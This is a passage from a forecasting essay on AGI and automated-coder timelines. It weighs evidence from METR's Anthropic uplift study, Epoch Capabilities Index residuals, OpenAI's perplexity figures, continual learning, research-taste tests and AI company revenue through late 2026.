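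Uplift may also not grow steadily. Under the bottleneck formula, AI can provide a 2x uplift without speeding up half of a programmer's work, but a 20x uplift requires that the tasks it doesn't speed up make up no more than 5% of the original time. The extrapolation therefore assumes that AI will remove the remaining bottlenecks at a steady pace, including those that have resisted it longest. METR's survey respondents apparently expected slower growth. Their forecast of a rise from 2x in March 2026 to 2.5x a year later implies a doubling time of more than 20 months, which would put AC in mid-2033. They may have been too cautious, since Todd found that most people underestimated recent progress, but a forecaster who expects weak links should still give slow growth some probability.

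METR's assessment offers another way to estimate present uplift. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, points out that if AI doubles the rate of capability gain, it must speed up researchers by far more. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally provides half the growth and AI affects only the algorithms, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving them requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, tripling the output with no extra computing power takes nine times as much research work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4x to 9x. She then raises her estimate to about 10x because researchers have already made the easiest improvements, so each new one takes more effort.

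That is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, a match Cotra finds surprisingly good. But the calculation magnifies small differences in METR's estimate. The table below applies her method, without the final adjustment, to several of METR's figures. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, then puts the resulting uplift into the AI Futures Project's formula with a five-month doubling time.

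| Acceleration at Anthropic | Part due to AI | Implied uplift for researchers | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest estimate) | 1.08x | 1.3x | Spring 2029 |
| 1.4x (with other companies' models) | 1.32x | 2.7x | Spring 2028 |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 6x | Summer 2027 |
| 2.9x (highest estimate) | 2.52x | 16x | End of 2026 |

The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean that Anthropic is about to prefer its AI to all its software engineers, while its researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The other rows are possible, but may be somewhat late, since AI probably speeds up coding more than research as a whole.

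For someone who shared Kokotajlo's guesses in August, METR's main estimate brings AC forward by about nine months, from May 2028 to summer 2027. The 1.4x estimate brings it forward by only about a month. The size of the shift therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic's progress since 2025 reflects a new speedup or is partly a recovery from a slow start. METR has studied only one company, and a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help answer that.

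## New models and larger training runs

Most AI companies don't let outsiders study how fast their research is moving, so forecasters rely heavily on the models the companies release. Comparing a new model's capabilities with what past trends predicted for its release date helps show whether progress is speeding up. Forecasters can also look at how much computing power (compute) went into the model, which helps them explain the pace of progress and therefore judge whether it can last.

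### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual tests saturate, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each test follow an S-curve, like the one METR uses for task lengths:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *d*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these values together so that the curves match the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests.

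Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50% on it, and a model at 160 should score 88%. A model at 170 should score 98%, and a model at 180 nearly 100%. Those last two scores are so close that the index has to rely on harder tests to distinguish the models.

The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but no particular score corresponds to AGI or an Automated Coder.

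Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores can change. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Opus 5 was at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol behind both at 161.1. A forecaster should therefore ignore differences of two or three points between models.

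### Measuring a release against the trend

A residual is the difference between a model's score and the score implied by the trend for its release date. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a trend of 15 points a year implies about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 167. The residual is one point, or less than a month of progress, so the release alone justified very little change in timelines.

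Epoch AI also publishes a fitted trend, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The table uses the fitted trend, which includes no models released after Fable 5.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend | 90% range | Residual |
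|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147–154 | −0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 159–167 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160–168 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160–169 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 162–171 | +1.7 |

The two July models did not set records, so their negative residuals are weak evidence of a slowdown. Astra's residual equals about six weeks of progress. If the pace had doubled in June, the trend would have reached about 168.6 by Astra's release. Astra's actual score is halfway between that figure and the 165.3 expected at a steady pace, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1.

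The two possibilities are much easier to tell apart over longer periods. By late November 2026, the steady trend reaches about 168.5 (range 165 to 175), and the doubled trend reaches 175. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi (thezvi) described as the latest frontier model in early December, would therefore need to score about 175 to be good evidence that the whole field had sped up since June. A score of 170 would be consistent with the steady trend.

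If a gain of roughly five points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, then 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's 3.6. This is a useful check on METR's trend, but the two measures use many of the same models and similar kinds of easily scored work.

### What a larger training run tests

Training a model with far more compute than earlier ones tests whether scale still improves AI. To learn from the test, a forecaster should state the expected gain before seeing the result.

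Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives one estimate of the gain. Meta trained the models within each Llama generation on roughly the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. In Epoch AI's data, the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 15 points more than the one with 7 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 points, or 4.6 points per tenfold increase. The scores for small models are very uncertain, but 5 to 10 points is a reasonable guess for a tenfold increase in the compute used to train an already large model.

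OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a test of this. OpenAI did not disclose its training compute, but outsiders commonly assumed it was about ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 11 points more than GPT-4, though two years of better methods account for part of that. The version of GPT-4o released three months earlier is a fairer comparison, although its compute is also unknown. GPT-4.5 scored 8 points more than that version. The gain was within the expected range and slightly above the trend for models without reasoning training.

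Many people were still disappointed, because OpenAI's own reasoning model, o1, had scored 142.7 two months before. GPT-4.5 was therefore good evidence that companies had found a better use for additional spending than larger models, though it provided little evidence that scaling had stopped working. Reasoning training kept overall progress on a faster trend, so people whose timelines depended on ever larger models had less reason to lengthen them than the disappointment suggested.

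GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend, though it too was seen as a disappointment. It provides little evidence about scale either way. Figures that OpenAI later published, discussed below, suggest that the company's gains in 2025 came mainly from what it did after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

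Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is harder to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described its gain on Anthropic's version of the index as about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders converted the result to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, only 1.5 points above the trend for the field.

The two results are not independent because, as a commenter on Todd's post points out, the conversion used Anthropic's own data. *Epoch AI*, an online reference note about the organisation, explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests and so isn't directly comparable with the public index. Todd adds that Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its high scores too high. A stretched scale would exaggerate the jump in points but not the ratio between the old and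 new rates of progress. That ratio does depend on when the change is assumed to have begun. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, one model later.

Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, the model learning general skills for long tasks, and AI helping with the research. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, it needed five times the compute, which the Llama comparison suggests would add 3.5 to 7 points. Anthropic found that the model was 5.8 points above its trend, and the extra compute could explain all of that.

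The calculation probably overstates compute's contribution, because the trend already includes the usual growth in training runs. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which is close to the industry's long-run trend. If so, the run was large for Anthropic but not for the field. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Better algorithms may therefore explain much of the jump, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic kept the details secret.

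Help from AI is the weakest explanation for this jump. Making six months of progress in two requires research to go three times as fast. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd thinks would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic thinks even the 4x productivity gain that staff reported with Mythos Preview would speed up progress by less than 2x, and staff had only weaker models to help them build it. METR's later finding that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration covers a longer period and more models, so it doesn't contradict this.

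The public scores suggest that catching up also played a part. Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the field's trend in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June 2026. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points over that period, of which the field's normal growth accounts for 7.6 and catching up for the other 4.9. A company can't keep catching up once it leads. Forecasters predicting when anyone will reach a milestone should therefore give more weight to the field's trend than to a jump by one company that had been behind.

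### What a public score leaves out

Outsiders usually have to infer a model's compute from indirect clues. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 was priced at double Claude Opus 4.8 and did unusually well on a test of factual knowledge. Larger open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) tend to score higher on that test. The price and the score both suggest a larger model, but a company can also raise its price because customers will pay it. Six weeks later, Claude Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI while costing about a quarter less per task on another set of tests. That improvement in efficiency makes the next large model cheaper to build or run, but a chart of the highest scores would not show it.

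Spending on reinforcement learning is even harder to see, because it doesn't have to make the model larger. Companies can also raise a model's score after training by letting it think for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's *AI #172*, argues that a score means little unless it is reported with the compute used to get it. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which use more compute per answer, scored 2 to 3 points higher than the standard versions. That is about two months of progress at the current rate, and several of the records in Epoch AI's trend belong to Pro versions. If companies stop increasing the compute used per answer, the trend will slow even if their models keep improving as before.

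Developers can also train for the tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, against a previous record of 7.8%. The test's makers attributed the gain to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private test of similar games. On a game with a less familiar combination of rules, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was also the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles, but a forecaster should give a fourfold gain on one public test much less weight than a similar gain on several private ones.

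Combined indices reduce the problem, but they can also disagree. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two performed about equally on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, though Astra made large gains on the company's separate coding index. A forecaster who chooses between indices after seeing the results can make almost any release look like a breakthrough or a failure.

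Each score is also dated by the model's release, not by when the model was ready. If the public trend is 14 points a year, a finished model held back for three months looks 3.5 points worse against it. Shelved releases and pauses make this worse. If the delay is always the same, the public trend has the right slope but runs late by that amount. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, so a public trend of 14 points a year would mean an internal trend of nearly 19.

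The delay between internal use and public release matters most for an Automated Coder, because a company would use it internally first. METR's study of Anthropic included three unreleased models, and OpenAI's recent figures include one that is further ahead than GPT-6.2. Forecasters who rely on public releases should therefore expect that milestone somewhat earlier than the trend implies, probably by months, unless they have already allowed for the delay.

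### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its models that avoids several of these problems. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each base model (a model as it is after pretraining) predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

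log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. Lower values mean better predictions, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The second column below converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

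| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not specified |

Private code is hard to train for, whether accidentally or deliberately, and a model's log-perplexity on it doesn't depend on how long the model thinks. The measure also changes as soon as pretraining ends, before any release. OpenAI had used it this way for years. According to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software, OpenAI already judged GPT-4.5 by its loss (another name for log-perplexity) on internal code because public tests had become unreliable.

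Perplexity and the ECI show progress happening at different times. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart, and then fell quickly in 2026. The ECI rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities but are 21 points apart on the ECI. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity captures almost none of the gains from reasoning training, so a period of flat perplexity is not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

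Several people doubt the exact shape of the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the curve isn't corrected for the change, it could hide some real improvement in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi thinks possible but unlikely. OpenAI also doesn't know the lowest perplexity any model could reach on this text. Near that limit, a small drop in perplexity could go with a large gain in ability.

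Comparing companies is difficult for similar reasons. Microsoft did it by using OpenAI's test text and tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief suggests measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token, so that companies with different tokenizers can be compared. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

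The most important result for timelines is that pretraining improved sharply in 2026. During 2024 and 2025, many people argued that it had stalled because companies were running out of good text. Someone who based a late forecast on that view should move it earlier, but a forecaster who extrapolated the ECI has much less reason to move, because the better base models had already contributed to the scores on its trend.

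The table can't be used to predict when a milestone will arrive. OpenAI says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity values, and it doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. The figures also don't show why pretraining improved. OpenAI attributes the faster pace mostly to long-term research and compute and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. If OpenAI published the training compute next to each perplexity, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

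## Abilities that AI systems are said to lack

Forecasters can't use the ECI or perplexity to predict which abilities the next model will gain, so some watch for a particular ability that current systems lack and that they think AGI requires, such as learning on the job. If AGI does require it, AGI can't arrive before the ability does. Its arrival would be strong evidence for an early date, and its continued absence is a reason to forecast a later one.

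Suppose a forecaster thinks AI lacks one important ability and has a 20% chance of gaining it by the end of 2030. Without that gap, she would give AGI a 50% chance by then. If AGI needs the ability and the two chances are independent, her forecast should be 10%. But AI might reach the same result another way. If she is only 70% sure that AGI needs the ability, her forecast more than doubles, to 22% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%).

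A forecaster can be wrong about whether an ability has arrived, because she observes only a test score. Suppose the ability has a 60% chance of arriving next year if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Its arrival would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of fast progress. But if systems with the ability pass the test 95% of the time and systems without it pass 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

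In an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a long history of AI achievements having much smaller effects than people expected. People thought that a machine that could win at chess or solve hard mathematics problems would change everything.

### Choosing which abilities to watch

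*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter first published in 2021, proposes a way to find the abilities that matter most. Machine-learning researchers first describe where their everyday methods fail, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each of these limits becomes a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that blocks the only route to something important, becomes a "canary", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

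To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They drew the arrows themselves, so they call the map far from definitive. It has three canaries:

| Canary | Meaning | What it should unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Representing the parts of a situation separately, so that a system can recombine them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
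| Flexible memory | Storing, recognising and reusing knowledge | Continual learning, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

Language models now write fluently and prove theorems, so if the map is right, they should already have variable binding. But nobody can say when they acquired it, because the milestone describes a system's internal representations and had no agreed test. It therefore failed as a warning sign, even if the map's arrows were correct. The map also implies that flexible memory should have become easier at about the same time as mathematics, and people still disagree about whether it did.

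Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because monitoring a false alarm does less harm than missing a real one. That makes sense for a government choosing what to monitor, but a forecaster who updated on every such canary would revise her timeline too often. The method also assumes a delay between a canary and the advances it makes possible, and Cremer and Whittlestone concede that this delay could be very short.

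### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why language models lack it. A model learns by changing its parameters, or weights, which stay fixed once the company releases it. Training it further on new material can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up stored notes. A model can also pick things up from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nothing carries that knowledge into the weights.

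The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known argument that learning from feedback matters in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He describes spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his show. The models were mediocre at tasks such as picking good clips from a transcript, and his feedback didn't improve them. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions. His human editors improved because they noticed many small things for themselves.

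In June 2025, Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would learn his preferences and audience as well in six months as a human editor would. He also expected this ability to learn on the job to have an enormous effect once it arrived, because copies of one model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned.

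Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the main reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that broad training plus learning within the context window might be enough, since a million tokens is more than a person could read in days or even weeks. He added that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that its coding agent lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel objected that a codebase is a written record of past work, which most jobs don't have. Amodei answered that reading the codebase had replaced months of learning on the job. That is a good answer for software, but it doesn't address jobs where nobody has written down what an employee needs to know.

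Context windows may also be too short. If a million tokens corresponds to two working weeks of reading, six months on the job would fill about 13 million. Transformer reported in early 2026 that the longest windows held 1 to 2 million. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, which would close that gap in less than a year. But Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already held about 2 million tokens, so the longest windows have not kept up that pace.

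Written notes take up less space but lose detail. Patel found that Anthropic's coding agent sometimes undid an improvement after summarising its session, because the summary left out why the change had been made. *When Memories Get Good* replies that newer models use their notes much better and bring up irrelevant ones less often, and it predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

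Other critics accept that current models learn poorly on the job but doubt that this will delay AI research. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, a process that reinforcement learning could imitate. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but he considers these differences of degree. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. An *AI 2027* co-author sees a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects automated coders to speed up the research needed to achieve it.

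Whether an AI needs continual learning depends on the milestone. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must by definition learn new skills, though it might do so using long context. An Automated Coder (AC) may not need to learn new skills, because code and its tests record much of what a newcomer has to learn.

#### What happened in 2026

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Google had recently published Nested Learning, a design in which some layers of a model change quickly while others stay stable. Transformer reports that the test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and that Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made a model forget a little less.

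By the end of the year, a start-up called Trajectory was selling something like this. According to Inc. Russia, it collects feedback from customers' work applications and automatically retrains open-source models on that feedback. Trajectory has raised $45 million, and its clients include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The claims about how well this works come from the company.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and to need another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level. He also pointed to an indirect indicator, which is that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, so continued heavy spending on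 it suggests that the companies don't expect that soon. The inference is imperfect, because a company might buy the environments to earn revenue in the meantime.

In a September 2026 interview, Millidge still counted continual learning as unsolved. But the interview's page carries a sponsor's advertisement for an assistant that uses a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits and choose clips, work he couldn't hand over in 2025. An advertisement is weak evidence, and Patel still employs editors, but it suggests that a text file can replace more of what editors learn than he expected.

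The stronger evidence comes from AI research. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems that apparently lack human-like continual learning. The lack of this ability is therefore now a much weaker reason to expect a late AC. For jobs that people learn mainly through practice, the evidence from 2026 is too thin to justify a large update in either direction.

#### A test that would separate the two views

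Patel's video editor example could be turned into a test. An employer would hire several new human editors and give the same work to an AI model whose weights and software stay unchanged for six months. The model could keep every transcript, correction and note. In the first and sixth months, the employer would judge first drafts of new videos without knowing who made them.

The important result is how much the model and the human editors each improve, because the model might start out better than a new employee. Suppose the employer accepts 40% of the human editors' first drafts in the first month and 80% in the sixth, while the model goes from 50% to 60%. The model's gain is a quarter of the humans' gain, which would support Patel. If the model went from 50% to 85%, context and notes would be enough for this job, and waiting for a breakthrough in continual learning would be a mistake. The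 test needs to use the same model throughout, since an upgrade could look like learning.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and new mathematics

Sceptics have also argued that language models only recombine what they saw in training and fail at anything truly new. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all the games. When the test launched in March, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

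In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on a second harness and beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the second harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context.

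The 62.7% score is the one to compare with the March scores, because other companies' models took the test under the same conditions. The same model scored 99.9% with better handling of context. That 37-point gain supports the view that memory tools can make up for fixed weights, at least in a short game with consistent rules. The benefit may not extend to messier material. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on an independent test of reasoning across long documents.

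OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might eventually date the creation of AGI to around the time of this model. The ARC Prize Foundation called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity. It had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not change its standard.

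The view that models can't work out unfamiliar rules at all is no longer tenable. For predicting a date, the likelihood ratio is probably closer to the 1.9 in the earlier example than to the 6, because developers had six months to practise on similar games and Claude Opus 5's gains on this test had already carried over poorly to a private one. The AI Futures Project made its large revision in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, and it seems right to give that report more weight than this test.

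Mathematics is a harder test of originality. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on a corrected version. But these problems have known answers, so even a perfect score does not require new mathematics.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Both results concern famous open problems. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without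 Lean proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof shows that the argument is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and judge whether the result is new and important. Forecasters can count the checked proofs as evidence now, but should wait for mathematicians to examine the rest. To estimate how reliable the model is, forecasters also need to know how many problems it attempted.

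Even a few original theorems proved by language models, once checked, would refute the claim that these models can't discover anything new. They would be weaker evidence of when AI could run a research programme, because testing a research idea usually takes longer and costs more than checking a proof.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It is hard to test because good judges disagree and the results may take years to appear. Three tests address these problems in different ways, but each has a serious weakness.

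Anthropic showed experienced AI safety researchers pairs of research proposals written by Claude, asked them to choose between the two, and kept the pairs on which they agreed. It then scored models on how often they made the same choice. *TASTE*, a post introducing the test, reports that 92 pairs remained. This filter gives each question a usable answer but removes the original or divisive proposals on which taste may matter most. One reader of the post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

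*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, instead of expert judges. It ranks papers by that rate and tests whether a model can predict the order. Citations are easy to count, but they also depend on fashion and the researchers' fame, so a model could do well by predicting popularity.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a third test, which uses real research sessions. Claude sees a project up to the point where the human researcher took a detour, then proposes the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knows how the project turned out, decides whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.7 won 50% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 60%. The post's conclusion that human taste was no longer better than Opus 4.7's is too strong, because the test covers moments when the human went off course. A model could win half of those comparisons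 and still have worse judgment than the human during the rest of a project. The judge may also prefer proposals that resemble its own.

Practical experience is less favourable to AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reports that agents given a hard AI research problem made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, held back mostly by poor ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue. On software projects with easy, clear checks, the same kind of setup did 3 to 12 months of useful work, because the agents could write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. He thinks agents' taste is improving considerably more slowly than their general abilities, and in spring 2026 he estimated that, at the current pace, it was at least several years from the level of top human experts.

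Despite this, in the same post he roughly doubles his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. Most of the change came from the unexpectedly strong software results. He also suspects that a lot of AI progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so very fast agents with mediocre taste could speed it up substantially while people supply the ideas. If so, a lack of taste would delay full automation but do much less to prevent a large speed-up, which would itself lead to AI with better taste sooner.

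Forecasters have changed their forecasts only slightly in response to direct evidence about research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste tasks with checkable answers. On his model's scale for how fast AI's research taste improves, Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his, which was already 3. Halstead took the results as a reason to expect AC somewhat sooner.

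Small changes to timeline estimates were appropriate, because the tasks had checkable answers and METR later found models weak at the parts of research that need judgement. A more convincing test would have researchers and models each choose experiments for the same open question. A lab would then run all the experiments on equal budgets, and judges who didn't know who had chosen each one would compare what they learned from it.

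## Revenue, usage and market prices

Revenue reflects buyers' own judgments of whether AI is worth the money, so it doesn't need the expert judges that a test of research taste does. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company that keeps paying more for AI is probably getting more useful work out of it. Revenue also pays for further progress. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI.

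For now, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. With enough revenue, they can outbid other users for the rest.

### Run rate and booked revenue

News reports usually quote a company's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters column based on one unnamed person (quoted in Willison, 2026). With this method, $100 million of one-off usage during those 28 days would add $1.3 billion to the run rate.

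Booked revenue is what a company records as earned over a completed period. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, but its run rate had reached about $9 billion by the end of that year. The run rate then rose ninefold in ten months, to $81 billion by the end of October 2026. Comparing that $81 billion with booked revenue for 2025 would overstate the growth as nearly eighteenfold.

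Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its filings let outsiders check its claims for the first time. US rules require an audit of a company's annual figures but not its quarterly ones.

| Company | Period | Amount | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | $13 billion | Run rate | Epoch AI's compilation |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
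| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Booked | Filing, audited |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | Run rate | Epoch AI's compilation |
| Anthropic | January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Booked | Filing |
| Anthropic | Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Booked | Filing |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Run rate | Unnamed source |
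| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Booked | Filing |
| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | $71 billion | Run rate | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | Run rate | Company disclosure |

The filings support the run rates. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that the $47 billion Anthropic disclosed in May equals $11.75 billion a quarter, and the company later reported $11.56 billion in revenue for that quarter. The unnamed source's $65 billion is also consistent with the filings. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports a rise from $71 billion in September to $81 billion in October. The midpoint between $65 billion and the September figure is $68 billion, which equals four times third-quarter revenue.

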